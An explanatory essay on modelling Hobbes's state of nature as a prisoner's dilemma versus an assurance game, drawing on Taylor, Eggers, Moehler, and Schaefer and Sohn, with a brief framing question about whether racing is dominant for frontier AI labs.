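# Hobbes's Natural Condition as a Prisoner's Dilemma, and Whether Racing Is the Dominant Strategy for AI Labs

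## Hobbes's natural condition and the games used to describe it

The natural condition, or state of nature, is Thomas Hobbes's name for life without a common power able to enforce peace. Hobbes argued that people in that condition are at war with one another and worse off than they would be at peace. Since the 1960s, many of his readers have restated this argument as a prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by attacking, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither attacks than if both do. Writers on artificial intelligence often use the same game to explain why the companies building the most capable systems do not slow down. Whether the game fits either case depends on the players' preferences, particularly on whether a player would attack even knowing that the other would not.

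The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes (1588–1679) left for Paris late in 1640 and stayed away from England until 1651, while civil war broke up the English state. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Hobbes*, he had ties to the royalist side and may also have feared punishment for defending absolute sovereignty. He wrote *Leviathan* late in the exile and published it in 1651.

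In his political works, Hobbes looked for principles for building a state that would not collapse from within, and he concluded that people should submit to an authority with undivided and unlimited power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes's Moral and Political Philosophy* traces this conclusion to his belief that virtually any government is better than a civil war. To make his case, he had to describe how people would live without a government, which he does in chapter 13 of *Leviathan*, titled *Of the Natural Condition of Mankind as Concerning Their Felicity and Misery* in the Standard Ebooks edition.

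Hobbes starts from the equality of people: even the weakest can kill the strongest, by a secret plot or in league with others, so nobody is safe and everybody has some hope of getting what he wants. Two people who want the same thing and cannot both have it become enemies. Hobbes names three causes of quarrel: competition, which makes people attack for gain; diffidence, his word for distrust, which makes them attack for safety; and glory, which makes them attack over slights as small as a smile or a difference of opinion. Distrust leads people to attack or subdue others before those others can attack them. Hobbes calls this anticipation and considers it the most reasonable way to protect oneself.

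Hobbes defines war as a known readiness to fight, which lasts for as long as "there is no assurance to the contrary". He compares it to bad weather, which consists in an inclination to rain over many days rather than in a shower or two. Two neighbours who have never fought are therefore at war in this sense if each knows that the other is ready to attack and each has only his own strength to rely on. Much of the damage comes from the readiness alone. Nobody can count on keeping a harvest, so nobody plants one, and shipping, building, science and the arts disappear for the same reason. Hobbes adds that the constant fear and danger of violent death is worst of all.

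Hobbes did not believe that the whole world had ever lived this way. His examples were peoples in America, whom he described, in the prejudiced terms of his time, as having no government beyond the family, and peaceful countries that fall into civil war. He also pointed to kings, who answer to no common power and keep forts, guns and spies along their frontiers. He says their stand-off does not bring the misery that individuals suffer in the natural condition, because kings protect their subjects' industry by arming. In his account, then, the harm done when both sides arm depends on who they are.

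Scholars still disagree about what drives the war. People might be too short-sighted to see where their conduct leads. Their pride, spite and envy might override their calmer judgment. Or people might reason well but be in a situation where the sensible choice for each is bad for all. Game theory is best suited to this last explanation.

### One round, two players, two choices

Game theory is the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In the simplest kind of game, two players each choose once between two options, neither knowing what the other has picked. Game theorists treat such choices as simultaneous even if one is made before the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives the example of two firms that commit to marketing campaigns months apart, neither knowing the other's plan when it decides.

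Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed the best-known game of this kind in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, which studied game theory for its possible use in nuclear strategy. Albert Tucker later named it the prisoner's dilemma and gave it its usual story. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, two bank robbers are held in separate cells. If only one confesses, that robber goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, both get token sentences on a firearms charge. Each robber does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both are worse off if they both confess than if they both stay silent.

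The silent option is called "cooperating" and the other "defecting". If both players cooperate, each gets R, the reward, and if both defect, each gets P, the punishment. If only one defects, the defector gets T, the temptation, and the cooperator gets S, the sucker's payoff. In the grid below, one player (Row) chooses a row, the other (Column) chooses a column, and each cell gives Row's payoff first.

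| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | R, R | S, T |
| **Row defects** | T, S | P, P |

A prisoner's dilemma is any game of this shape with T > R > P > S. Applied to Hobbes, "cooperate" means holding back and "defect" means attacking. Pomona College's *The State of Nature*, a set of teaching notes on *Leviathan*, calls these options "wait" and "anticipate". Each person ranks the outcomes, from best to worst, as striking someone who waits, both waiting, both striking, and waiting while the other strikes.

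If 4 stands for the best outcome and 1 for the worst, then T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 1. Only the order matters, so any other four numbers in the same order would do. A payoff can reflect anything a player cares about, including other people's safety, so even players with generous aims can face a prisoner's dilemma if their aims differ.

A player's best reply is the option that gives them the most, given what the other player does. A dominant strategy is better than the alternatives whatever the other player does, so when each player has two options, it is the best reply to both of the other player's options. An equilibrium, or Nash equilibrium after the mathematician John Nash, is a set of choices in which each player's choice is a best reply to the others' (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Game Theory and Ethics*, 2021), so no player can gain by changing their choice alone.

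In the prisoner's dilemma, if Column holds back, Row gets 3 by holding back and 4 by attacking. If Column attacks, Row gets 1 by holding back and 2 by attacking. Row gets more by attacking in either case, so attacking is Row's dominant strategy, and the same is true for Column. The only equilibrium is for both to attack, which gives each player 2. Both would prefer to get 3 each by both holding back, but neither can bring that about alone, and a player who stops attacking while the other continues drops from 2 to 1.

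Row can reach this result without any view about what Column wants, whether Column is rational, or how likely an attack is. The argument from dominance is therefore very strong where its premises hold. It also does not depend on distrust, one of Hobbes's three causes of quarrel.

### Greed and fear

Defecting is dominant when two conditions hold. T > R, which researchers call the greed condition, means that a player does better by defecting even against someone sure to cooperate. P > S, the fear condition, means that a player does better by defecting against someone who defects. *Fairness over Equality* (2026), a paper on cooperation among artificial agents, uses these conditions to sort games: a prisoner's dilemma meets both, a stag hunt (another name for the assurance game described below) meets only the fear condition, and the game of chicken meets only the greed condition. In chicken,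 two drivers speed towards each other and each wants the other to swerve, but a driver who knows that the other won't swerve is better off swerving.

*Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* uses "greed" and "fear" only for differences between payoffs, not for feelings or thoughts, so the labels are not judgements of character. Someone who would attack a peaceful neighbour to feed a starving family meets the greed condition, and someone who calmly prefers fighting back to submitting meets the fear condition.

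The fear condition is easy to accept for Hobbes's people, because a person whose neighbour is certain to attack will usually do better armed and fighting than sitting still. The greed condition is much harder to accept. It requires that a person do better by attacking a neighbour who is certain to hold back, and self-defence gives no reason to do that. Anyone who says that attacking is dominant in the natural condition must therefore also accept that people there would attack even those they knew to be harmless.

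The table shows how the game changes with the order of the payoffs. Each game's grid takes up two lines, with Row's payoff first. The last column lists the equilibria in which each player settles on a single option.

| Game | Payoff order and conditions met | Row's choice | Column cooperates | Column defects | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | Cooperate | 3, 3 | 1, 4 | Both defect |
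| | greed and fear | Defect | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | |
| Assurance game | R > T > P > S | Cooperate | 4, 4 | 1, 3 | Both cooperate; both defect |
| | fear only | Defect | 3, 1 | 2, 2 | |
| Deadlock | T > P > R > S | Cooperate | 2, 2 | 1, 4 | Both defect |
| | greed and fear | Defect | 4, 1 | 3, 3 | |
| Harmony | R > S > T > P | Cooperate | 4, 4 | 3, 2 | Both cooperate |
| | neither | Defect | 2, 3 | 1, 1 | |

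In deadlock, as in the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is dominant and both players defect. But both prefer this result to mutual cooperation, so there is nothing for a sovereign or a treaty to fix. Besides greed and fear, the prisoner's dilemma therefore also requires that both players prefer peace, or mutual cooperation, to mutual defection (R > P). In harmony, cooperating is dominant, so the problem doesn't arise.

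Swapping T and R turns the prisoner's dilemma into the assurance game. Peace with a peaceful neighbour is then worth 4, and attacking that neighbour is worth 3. Attacking is still the best reply to an attack, since 2 beats 1, but holding back is now the best reply to holding back, since 4 beats 3. Neither option is dominant any more, and there are two equilibria, one of which both players prefer. The assurance game is also called the stag hunt, after a passage in Rousseau in which two hunters can bring down a stag together, but either can leave the other and catch a hare alone. A hunter who is sure of the partner goes for the stag, but one who has doubts may settle for the hare. How much doubt it takes depends on the sizes of the payoffs as well as their order.

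Swapping one game for the other changes the players' reason for attacking more than it changes their observable behaviour. Mutual attack is an equilibrium in both games, so two people who attack each other might be playing either one. Their behaviour differs between the games if one can move first and the other can see that move. In the assurance game, the first mover can safely hold back, knowing that the other will then prefer to hold back too. In the prisoner's dilemma, the other player would attack a peaceful first mover because T > R, so a first mover who foresees this attacks.

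The players need not have the same payoffs. If Row has the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma and Column has those of the assurance game, Row will attack because attacking is its dominant strategy. Column would keep the peace with a peaceful neighbour, but it can predict Row's attack, and its best reply is to attack too. Both end up at war, though both would have preferred peace. One player who meets the greed condition is enough to produce this result, provided the other player knows that the condition is met.

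### The question for Hobbes's people and for AI labs

The dispute over Hobbes is about whether T, the payoff for attacking someone who cooperates, is greater than R, the payoff for mutual cooperation. In *Unravelling into war* (2021), a paper on game-theoretic models of *Leviathan*, Schaefer and Sohn ask whether striking first is the best response because it strictly dominates cooperation or because trust is so hard to establish. If T > R for Hobbes's people, assurances of peace won't help, and only a change in the payoffs, such as a sovereign's punishments, will stop the fighting. If R > T, they fight because they cannot rely on one another, and good evidence of the other side's intentions could be enough to stop them.

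The same question arises for AI companies. A frontier lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that develops AI systems at or near the limit of what anyone can build. For such a lab, racing means developing at full speed, and restraint means slowing or stopping until it judges the work safe. If racing is the dominant strategy, a lab would prefer to race even if it were certain that its rivals would show restraint. If a lab would instead prefer restraint in that case, labs may still race just as hard because each expects the others to race.

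## The case for reading the natural condition as a prisoner's dilemma

Hobbes argues for anticipation in the first four paragraphs of chapter 13. Anyone who reads the argument as a prisoner's dilemma must find all four payoffs, in the right order, in those paragraphs or in nearby passages. Three of the payoffs are fairly easy to place, but the fourth, T, is harder.

### From equality to anticipation

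Hobbes begins with equality of strength, then claims that people are even more equal in mind, because prudence comes from experience, which everyone gains equally over time. As evidence, he half-jokingly observes in the Standard Ebooks text that almost everyone is content with his own wits, and that there is no better sign of an equal distribution than everyone being content with his share.

In *The Possibility of Cooperation*, Taylor (1987) takes the equality premise to mean that nobody controls the outcome alone. He considers it superfluous once the situation is modeled as a prisoner's dilemma, since each player's payoff in that game already depends on what the other does. But the premise still matters, because someone too weak to subdue anybody could never get T, and someone too strong for others to hurt would have no reason to fear S.

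Hobbes holds that equality of ability produces "equality of hope in the attaining of our ends". Eggers (2011) argues in *Hobbes and game theory revisited* that this hope is realistic rather than vain, because a person who sees that he is roughly a match for others is right to think that he could win. If the hope were vain, better judgement might be enough to prevent the war.

Hobbes says that two people with equal hopes become enemies when they want the same thing, "which nevertheless they cannot both enjoy". He doesn't say how often this happens. Eggers points out that people in the natural condition may not be competing at all, or may be competing for things they could do without, in which case one of them can give way. The fight is unavoidable only when both need the same thing to survive. Eggers thinks Hobbes's argument works as long as such cases sometimes arise, so it requires only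 local or occasional scarcity.

These fights make everyone insecure, even people who are not fighting. In Hobbes's example, a person who plants, sows or builds can expect others to join forces and take what he has produced, and perhaps his liberty or life. A successful invader then faces the same danger from the next one. Hobbes calls this insecurity diffidence, and a person can feel it without having a low opinion of any particular neighbour.

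Hobbes concludes that no way for a man to secure himself is "so reasonable, as anticipation", which has to go on until no remaining power is great enough to endanger him. He says that self-preservation requires no less. He adds that some people enjoy conquest and take it further than their safety requires, so even those who would be content "within modest bounds" could not survive for long by defence alone. Eggers points out that Hobbes begins that sentence with "also". Hobbes is therefore presenting the lovers of conquest as an extra reason for anticipation, so he must have thought the argument worked without them.

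### What Hobbes must believe for each payoff

The grid below uses the options "wait" and "attack" and gives your own payoff in each case.

| | The other waits | The other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **You wait** | R = 3: peace | S = 1: loss of goods, liberty or life |
| **You attack** | T = 4: mastery of the other | P = 2: war |

S has to be the worst outcome, and Hobbes plainly thinks it is. In chapter 14 of *Leviathan*, he writes that a man who gave up his right to use force while others kept theirs would "expose himself to prey".

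For P to be better than S, fighting must offer a better chance than sitting still. Pomona College's notes explain that attackers get to fight on the terms that suit them best, especially if they surprise their opponent. When both attack, each at least denies the other that full advantage. Equality also matters, because it means nobody is so outmatched that resistance is hopeless.

R is better than P if people prefer peace to war. Hobbes describes the miseries of war and also lists the passions that incline people to peace: fear of death, desire for the things that make life comfortable, and hope of getting them by work. He attributes these passions to people in general, so the preference for peace doesn't depend on being unusually gentle.

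That leaves T > R, the greed condition. Hobbes never ranks these two outcomes in chapter 13, so his readers have to supply the reasons for putting T above R.

One possible reason is plunder, since Hobbes says competition makes people "invade for gain". But he also describes the gains of peace at length.

Security is a better reason to attack a neighbour who is certain to wait. He is no threat, but his land, cattle and labour would make an attacker stronger against everyone else, and Hobbes tells people to go on mastering others until no dangerous power is left. Eggers similarly argues that once people notice they may have to fight over something vital, they will try to gather enough power and goods never to need such a fight, and will attack even neighbours who seem peaceful. He doesn't accept that attacking is dominant for everyone, but he suspects that this pressure explains why the prisoner's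 dilemma reading has lasted.

However, the argument from security depends on third parties, whom a two-player grid leaves out. If they pose little danger, or if a peaceful neighbour is worth more as an ally than as a conquest, R may still be greater than T.

Taylor finds another reason in Hobbes's view that people care about being ahead of others. He quotes Hobbes as saying that man "can relish nothing but what is eminent", and defines a person's eminence over another as the difference between their payoffs. Each person then tries to maximise a weighted average of his own payoff and his eminence. Taylor gives a numerical example in which both count equally:

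| Outcome for one player | Own payoff | Eminence over the other | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks while the other waits (T) | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Both wait (R) | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Both attack (P) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Waits while the other attacks (S) | −2 | −3 | −2.5 |

If these players cared only about their own payoffs, they would rather live in peace with a peaceful neighbour, which is worth 2, than attack him, which is worth 1. When eminence counts for half, attacking him is worth 2 and peace only 1, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. With these numbers, a weight slightly above a quarter is enough to make it one. If eminence carried all the weight, peace and war would be worth the same, because neither puts anybody ahead.

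The example shows that one widely shared trait could be enough to produce the greed condition. Taylor does not rely on the example. He believes the game is already a prisoner's dilemma even without eminence, in which case adding eminence makes cooperation harder still.

Hobbes's war is "of every man, against every man", so the game should also work with more than two players. Taylor's version for larger groups has three conditions. First, each person does better by defecting, however many of the others cooperate. Second, everyone is better off if all cooperate than if all defect. Third, a defector does better when at least some of the others cooperate than when none do. The first condition includes the greed condition, because it covers the case in which all the others cooperate.

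### Who proposed the reading, and for which choice

The prisoner's dilemma reading dates from the 1960s. *Why Hobbes' State of Nature is Best Modeled by an Assurance Game* (Moehler 2009) cites Brian Barry's *Political Argument* (1965), David Gauthier's *The Logic of Leviathan* (1969) and John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) for the one-shot version. Eggers calls Gauthier's book the pioneering study. Schaefer and Sohn report that Rawls called Hobbes's state of nature the "classical example" of the prisoner's dilemma.

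Schaefer and Sohn also report that Gauthier compared the natural condition to international disarmament. Each of two states would most like to be the only one with weapons and least like to be the only one without them, and both would rather disarm together than stay armed together. Neither disarms, because each is better off keeping its weapons whatever the other does.

The comparison makes the structure easy to see, but it fits Hobbes's individuals better than his kings. He thought armed kings spare their subjects the misery of the natural condition, so the gap between R and P should be smaller for kings than for individuals. Two kings who preferred their armed stand-off to mutual disarmament would be in deadlock.

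Disarming is also a different choice from not attacking. A state can keep its weapons without using them, and a person can keep the right to use force and still leave his neighbours alone. Eggers distinguishes three problems: whether to attack first, whether to keep a covenant (Hobbes's word for an agreement that at least one side has promised to carry out later), and whether people could leave the natural condition by agreeing to set up a sovereign. Each could be a different game, though writers on Hobbes often treat them as one problem.

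In Schaefer and Sohn's account of Gauthier and Rawls, each person chooses whether to attack. Taylor's main argument is about agreements. He first published it in *Anarchy and Cooperation* (1976), and his chapter on Hobbes and Hume is the only one he kept intact in the 1987 revision. In his version, a person cooperates by laying aside the right of nature, the freedom to do whatever one judges necessary to stay alive, and defects by keeping that right and pursuing their own ends without restraint.

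Taylor then tries to show that defecting is dominant. If everyone else keeps the right of nature, a person who gives it up becomes prey, so he should keep it too. If two people have made a covenant, neither should carry out his part when he expects the other not to. Hobbes makes the point about covenants without mentioning what people other than the two parties are doing, and Taylor infers that a single defector is enough to make defecting the better choice.

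This leaves the case in which everyone else cooperates, and here Taylor finds Hobbes's argument "not wholly satisfactory". Hobbes argues that keeping a covenant the other party has already carried out "is not against reason", because nobody can survive alone in the natural condition and a man who cheats those who help him cannot count on finding allies again. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, however, the man should cheat.

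Taylor, who gives one of the most detailed defences of the prisoner's dilemma reading, therefore doubts the one-shot form and leans towards a repeated game, in which people cooperate for as long as the others do. Such cooperation is precarious because it requires everyone to care enough about the future and to make their cooperation depend on everybody else's. Taylor suggests this may be why Hobbes wanted a sovereign, though he admits that Hobbes says very little about how people weigh future benefits.

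Taylor also mentions a shorter argument, based on the passage on anticipation. Hobbes could mean that a man should attack because others probably will, and that attacking would be his best choice even if they did not. Taylor says this may be "reading too much into too little", and the passage does seem to support only the first claim. Hobbes recommends anticipation as a remedy for diffidence, or distrust, which gives a man no reason to attack someone he is sure will not attack him.

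Later writers have applied the same game to different choices. Mintoff (1993), in *Rational Intention, Rational Action*, has the players choose whether to give up their right to use force, and labels the four outcomes "civil society", "I exploit you", "you exploit me" and "war of all against all". He uses the reading only as an illustration, and says it was already common. Haji (1989), in *The "inescapable" prisoner's dilemma*, applies the game to keeping contracts, and McLean (1981), in *The Social Contract in Leviathan and the Prisoner's Dilemma Supergame*, applies it to keeping an agreement to obey a sovereign.

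The difference matters most for T. A man who has received his partner's goods and keeps his own has gained without a fight or immediate risk, whereas one who attacks a harmless neighbour may be hurt, and loses a peaceful neighbour even if he wins. The greed condition is therefore easier to believe for a broken agreement than for an attack, at least if we ignore what happens afterwards. But broken agreements are the case in which Hobbes argues that cheating is unwise. Evidence about covenants can't simply be treated as evidence about attacks.

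Eggers thinks the choice to attack is the one that matters for Hobbes's purpose. Hobbes wants to persuade people who already live under a government not to risk losing it, so he only has to show how bad life without one would be. He derives the war from competition and anticipation, before he says anything about covenants.

### What the reading explains

The greatest strength of the one-shot prisoner's dilemma is that it makes war the only equilibrium. In the assurance game, peace is an equilibrium too, and Taylor argues that both players would expect it, since both like it best. He says that if everyone in the natural condition would cooperate as long as the others did, "Hobbes's problem disappears". That conclusion is too strong, because people who aren't sure of one another may still attack. But he is right that the order of the payoffs doesn't by itself lead to war in an assurance game,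 the way it does in a prisoner's dilemma.

The reading also explains how people can prefer peace and still fight. According to Eggers, many of Hobbes's contemporaries thought he contradicted himself by having reason lead people into a condition contrary to reason. The prisoner's dilemma shows there is no contradiction.

The prisoner's dilemma doesn't require any player to make a mistake, so it fits *Leviathan* better than Hobbes's earlier books. Eggers finds that irrationality plays a larger part in *The Elements of Law* and *De Cive*, and that Hobbes tries hard in *Leviathan* to derive the war from the rational pursuit of self-preservation. Game theorists call people rational if they act consistently and choose effective means to their ends, whatever those ends are, so even someone driven by hatred can be rational.

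The prisoner's dilemma also makes clear why force is needed. Taylor's analysis shows that in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, safety alone would not make anyone cooperate without the sovereign's punishments. This conflicts with Barry's remark, which Taylor quotes, that keeping a covenant is always in your interest if you can do it without exposing yourself, and that the sovereign's main job is therefore to make it safe.

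The punishments need not come from an absolute sovereign, though. Taylor points out that Hobbes's premises show only that people need some form of coercion they can see works. He notes that the informal controls of small communities have kept the peace in many societies without a state.

Schaefer and Sohn want a model to end in war, but they also want it to include people with different preferences, to make uncertainty about those preferences matter, and to produce war even if nobody prefers conquest to peace. The one-shot prisoner's dilemma meets none of these three further requirements. Both players rank the outcomes the same way, and both would attack a peaceful opponent.

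Schaefer and Sohn test whether uncertainty changes players' choices by comparing a game in which players are unsure of each other with the same game without the uncertainty. In a prisoner's dilemma, players choose the same way in both versions, so diffidence, which Hobbes puts immediately before anticipation, has no effect on what anyone does.

### Kavka's repeated game

All of this assumes a single round, in which an attack has no later consequences. Gregory Kavka, in a 1983 paper and a 1986 book, modelled the natural condition as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which people also care about their reputations. Haji quotes him as saying that the state of nature has a "multiparty prisoner's dilemma structure", but Kavka denied that attacking first is always rational. Moehler reports that he thought an attacker invites defensive violence and marks herself out as the person to eliminate first.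 The prediction of a repeated game depends on whether the players know when it will end. If they do, both will attack in the last round, since there are no later rounds to consider. Nothing done in the second-to-last round can then change the last one, so they attack there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. If the game has no known end and the players care enough about later rounds, peace can be an equilibrium, because each can threaten to answer an attack with attacks of their own. Constant war is also an equilibrium, as are countless patterns in between. Schaefer and Sohn object that such a game predicts neither war nor peace, while Hobbes meant to show that war is inevitable. Jean Hampton, who also used a repeated game, explained the war by supposing that some people are too short-sighted to see that they will meet again. But then the war depends on their foolishness,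 and the reading loses one of its main attractions. Even in a repeated game, the greed condition must still hold in each round taken by itself.

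## Whether Hobbes's people prefer attacking to peace

Hobbes comes closest to ranking T against R in his passage on anticipation, where he contrasts people who enjoy conquest with others who "would be glad to be at ease within modest bounds". Those who enjoy conquest clearly meet the greed condition. If the modest people meet it too, attacking is dominant for everyone. If they don't, the prisoner's dilemma describes only those who enjoy conquest.

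### What the modest want

Hobbes says that the modest would "otherwise" be glad to be at ease, meaning that they invade because they are in danger. Eggers reads Hobbes as saying that people should attack only because they cannot be sure that others will behave peacefully, whereas players whose dominant strategy is to attack would do so even if they were sure. He considers this mismatch a more serious problem than the usual complaints that the game has only two players and a single round.

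Chung (2015) reaches a similar conclusion in *Hobbes's State of Nature*. He argues that Hobbes attributes the war more to uncertainty about other people than to selfishness, and that any game-theoretic model without uncertainty is therefore wrong. In his own model, universal conflict can break out even though most people would strictly prefer to cooperate.

Chapter 11 of *Leviathan* supports this reading. Schaefer and Sohn point to Hobbes's explanation there that a man may keep seeking more power because he needs it to secure what he already has, and not always because he "cannot be content with a moderate power". In chapter 13, Hobbes defends conquest on the same ground, saying that others ought to allow it because a man needs it to preserve himself. This defence doesn't cover attacking someone known to be harmless, unless the attack makes the attacker safer in some other way.

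A modest man might prefer attacking a harmless neighbour to peace if seizing the neighbour's land and men would strengthen him against a conqueror he expects next year. This argument from security is probably the best support in Hobbes's text for the prisoner's dilemma reading.

But the modest man still attacks out of fear, though of a conqueror rather than his neighbour. When the game includes everyone, attacking is dominant only if it is the better choice even when all the others hold back. If they do, there is no conqueror to prepare for, and the modest man has no reason to attack. Fear of third parties can therefore satisfy the greed condition between two neighbours without making attack dominant in Hobbes's war of everyone against everyone.

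Hobbes changed the passage in the Latin *Leviathan* of 1668. The English text introduces the lovers of conquest with "also", but the Latin uses *quoniam* ("since"), which makes them look like the only reason for modest people to attack. Eggers prefers the English version because the Latin isn't fully coherent, as Hobbes still derives the need for anticipation partly from competition over survival. In both versions, modest people attack because of what others may do to them, so the change hardly affects the greed condition.

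### Quarrels over goods, and the price of a reputation

Modest people can still meet the greed condition when they compete for goods. Eggers treats taking a thing that two people want as a separate choice from attacking a person. If neither needs the thing to survive, even a modest person would most like to take it unopposed, so T > R. But he would rather give it up than fight over it, so he doesn't meet the fear condition, and two such people are playing a game of chicken.

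If both people need the thing to survive, whoever gives it up dies. T is then certain survival, P is a chance of survival, and R and S are both certain death. Each person does better by taking the thing, whatever the other does, and both prefer P to R. This is close to deadlock, and an assurance of peace would be useless to either of them. Neither kind of quarrel between modest people is a prisoner's dilemma.

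Schaefer and Sohn find a similar contest in chapter 11, where they read Hobbes as treating power as zero-sum, meaning that one person's gain is another's loss. But not everything people care about in the natural condition can be zero-sum, because Hobbes insists that two people are both better off at peace than at war.

Kavka objects that attacking first makes the attacker a target, which also affects T. If becoming a target lowers T below R, the greed condition fails, even for someone who would happily rob a neighbour in secret.

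The objection requires onlookers to tell an attacker from a defender and oppose the attacker, but they might join him instead. Schaefer and Sohn quote Hobbes, who says that "Reputation of Power, is Power" because it attracts people who need protection. They add that a reputation for weakness or mercy makes someone an appealing target. A successful attack could therefore raise T by attracting followers or lower it by making enemies, and Hobbes doesn't say which effect is larger.

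### Moehler's assurance game

If modest people prefer peace with a peaceful neighbour to conquering him, and prefer fighting back to being conquered, they have the payoffs of an assurance game. Moehler argues in *Why Hobbes' State of Nature is Best Modeled by an Assurance Game* that this game is the right model for the whole natural condition.

Moehler's main textual evidence is the order of Hobbes's laws of nature. The second law requires people to lay down their right of nature, and the third requires them to keep their covenants. According to Schaefer and Sohn, Moehler thinks these laws deal with separate problems. In the natural condition, everyone is willing to give up the right if they can be certain that the others are too, so they lack only assurance. Getting people to comply with agreements they could profitably break becomes a problem only after they have established a society.

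Hobbes's "Foole", who denies that there is always reason to keep an agreement, would profit from breaking agreements. Moehler supposes, for example, that the Foole gets 6 from cheating undetected and −2 if the sovereign catches and kills him. If the chance of detection is 3/8, cheating is worth 3 on average, less than the 4 he gets from mutual cooperation. The sovereign's punishments then turn the Foole's prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game.

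Moehler's argument is about giving up a right and keeping agreements, which are different choices from attacking. Eggers notes that most writers who favour the prisoner's dilemma rely on what Hobbes says about anticipation, while those who favour the assurance game tend to rely on what he says about covenants. Both groups could be right about the passages they use. Hobbes's remark about modest people is therefore better evidence for Moehler's game than the order of the laws is, because he makes it while discussing attack.

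Moehler accounts for the lovers of conquest by placing them in an "extended" state of nature, separate from the state of nature proper. Schaefer and Sohn reject this distinction, since Hobbes includes these people in chapter 13 and says that others attack partly because of them. Some authors instead put aggressive and modest players in the same model.

### How sure a modest person must be

In an assurance game, the better choice depends on how likely the other player is to hold back. Call this probability p. A player who holds back gets R with probability p and S otherwise. A player who attacks gets T with probability p and P otherwise. Holding back is the better bet when

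pR + (1 − p)S > pT + (1 − p)P

or, after rearranging,

p(R − T) > (1 − p)(P − S).

Solving for p gives the belief threshold, p*, above which a player should hold back:

p* = (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S)).

A player loses R − T by attacking someone who would have held back, and P − S by holding back against someone who attacks. The larger P − S is relative to R − T, the surer the player must be that the other will hold back before holding back is the better choice.

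Moehler sets R = 4, T = 3, P = 0 and S = −2. If p is the probability that the neighbour holds back, holding back is worth 4p − 2(1 − p) and attacking is worth 3p. The two are equal when p = 2/3, so a modest person should hold back only if he thinks his neighbour is more than twice as likely to hold back as to attack.

Other numbers in the same order can give very different thresholds:

| R | T | P | S | Belief threshold p* |
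|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 0 | −2 | 2/3, or about 67% |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | −9 | 9/10, or 90% |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | −99 | 99/100, or 99% |
| 10 | 3 | 0 | −2 | 2/9, or about 22% |

In the second and third rows, being attacked while holding back is worse than in Moehler's example, so the threshold is higher. In the last row, peace is worth more, and a modest person should hold back even if he thinks an attack is more likely than not. Calculating p* for Hobbes's people requires knowing how much better or worse each outcome is, but Eggers points out that Hobbes gives neither these amounts nor any probabilities. Moehler's 2/3 is an illustration and cannot be derived from *Leviathan*.

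Kavka's objection can lower both T and the threshold. Suppose that anyone who attacks loses 1 because others turn against him, even if his neighbour attacked too. In Moehler's example, T then falls to 2, P to −1, and the threshold from 2/3 to 1/3.

A prisoner's dilemma has no belief threshold, because T > R means the left side of the rearranged inequality is never positive. Holding back has the lower expected payoff even when p = 1. Under Moehler's payoffs, a modest person who puts p at one half will attack, just as a player in a prisoner's dilemma would. If both became certain that the other side would hold back, only the modest person would switch to holding back.

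### Whether war still follows

The assurance game fits modest people better, but it makes war harder to derive. Schaefer and Sohn object that universal cooperation is one of its equilibria, so the game gives no reason to think war is inevitable. They believe Hobbes meant to deduce war from his premises, as in geometry, and don't think a model with a peaceful equilibrium can reproduce that deduction.

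They add that cooperation fails in an assurance game only because neither player knows what the other has chosen. In the natural condition, people could talk, signal their intentions or act one after the other.

Talk alone may not be enough to secure peace. With Moehler's numbers, someone who plans to attack gets 3 if his neighbour holds back and 0 if the neighbour attacks too, so he has the same reason to promise peace as someone who means it. Schaefer and Sohn cite experiments in which communication made the mutually preferred equilibrium overwhelmingly likely, but the participants, unlike Hobbes's people, were not risking their lives.

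Without communication, the outcome could depend on how risky each choice is. Peace is payoff dominant in Moehler's game, meaning that both players do better in it than in any other equilibrium. But war is risk dominant, which in a game like this means that a player who thought the other was equally likely to attack or hold back would do better to attack. At those odds, attacking is worth 1.5 on average and holding back is worth 1.

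Schaefer and Sohn report that models in which successful behaviour spreads through a population generally favour the risk-dominant equilibrium. But they mention models with slightly different assumptions in which cooperation frequently wins. The assurance game can therefore make war likely, but not certain.

How much this matters depends on what Hobbes was trying to prove. War in his sense requires only a known readiness to fight, and the assurance game explains fairly well why neighbours who distrust each other stay ready. It doesn't show that they must come to distrust each other.

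Eggers thinks that modest people will attack anyway, because holding back could lead to immediate death or subjection. Hobbes says that people want to avoid death above all, and in the natural condition nobody can be sure what others will do. Eggers therefore expects people to follow a maximin rule, choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In Moehler's example, the worst outcome of holding back is −2 and the worst outcome of attacking is 0, so a person following the rule attacks.

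The maximin rule leads to Hobbes's war, but it ignores how likely each outcome is. Suppose a modest person with Moehler's payoffs is 99% sure that his neighbour will hold back. Holding back has an expected value of 3.94 for him and attacking only 2.97, but under the maximin rule he still attacks.

The fear of death doesn't clearly favour attacking either, since people who attack each other can also die. Eggers needs to say that death is less likely for someone who attacks. He makes a similar comparison elsewhere, in reply to Slomp and La Manna, who had argued that the natural condition is a game of chicken, in which people would rather submit than fight. Eggers says that a person caught by surprise may die before he can submit, and has worse prospects than one who enters the fight on more equal terms. This is a good defence of the fear condition, but if Eggers counts the chances of surviving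 a fight, he must also count the chance that there will be no fight.

Eggers accepts that whether modest people are right to attack depends on the probability and value of each outcome, which Hobbes's text doesn't supply. People who can't estimate the probabilities, or don't trust their estimates, could use the maximin rule to decide, but Hobbes's premises don't require everyone to use it.

### When attacking is only the best reply to fear

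Eggers says that modest people will end up attacking "as if" attacking were strictly dominant. This describes their behaviour and is compatible with R > T. Other writers go further and say that attacking is dominant. Schaefer and Sohn quote Chung's lemma that a preemptive attack is "the dominant strategy for everybody regardless of his/her type". Yet the modest people in Chung's model attack because they don't know what type of person they are facing.

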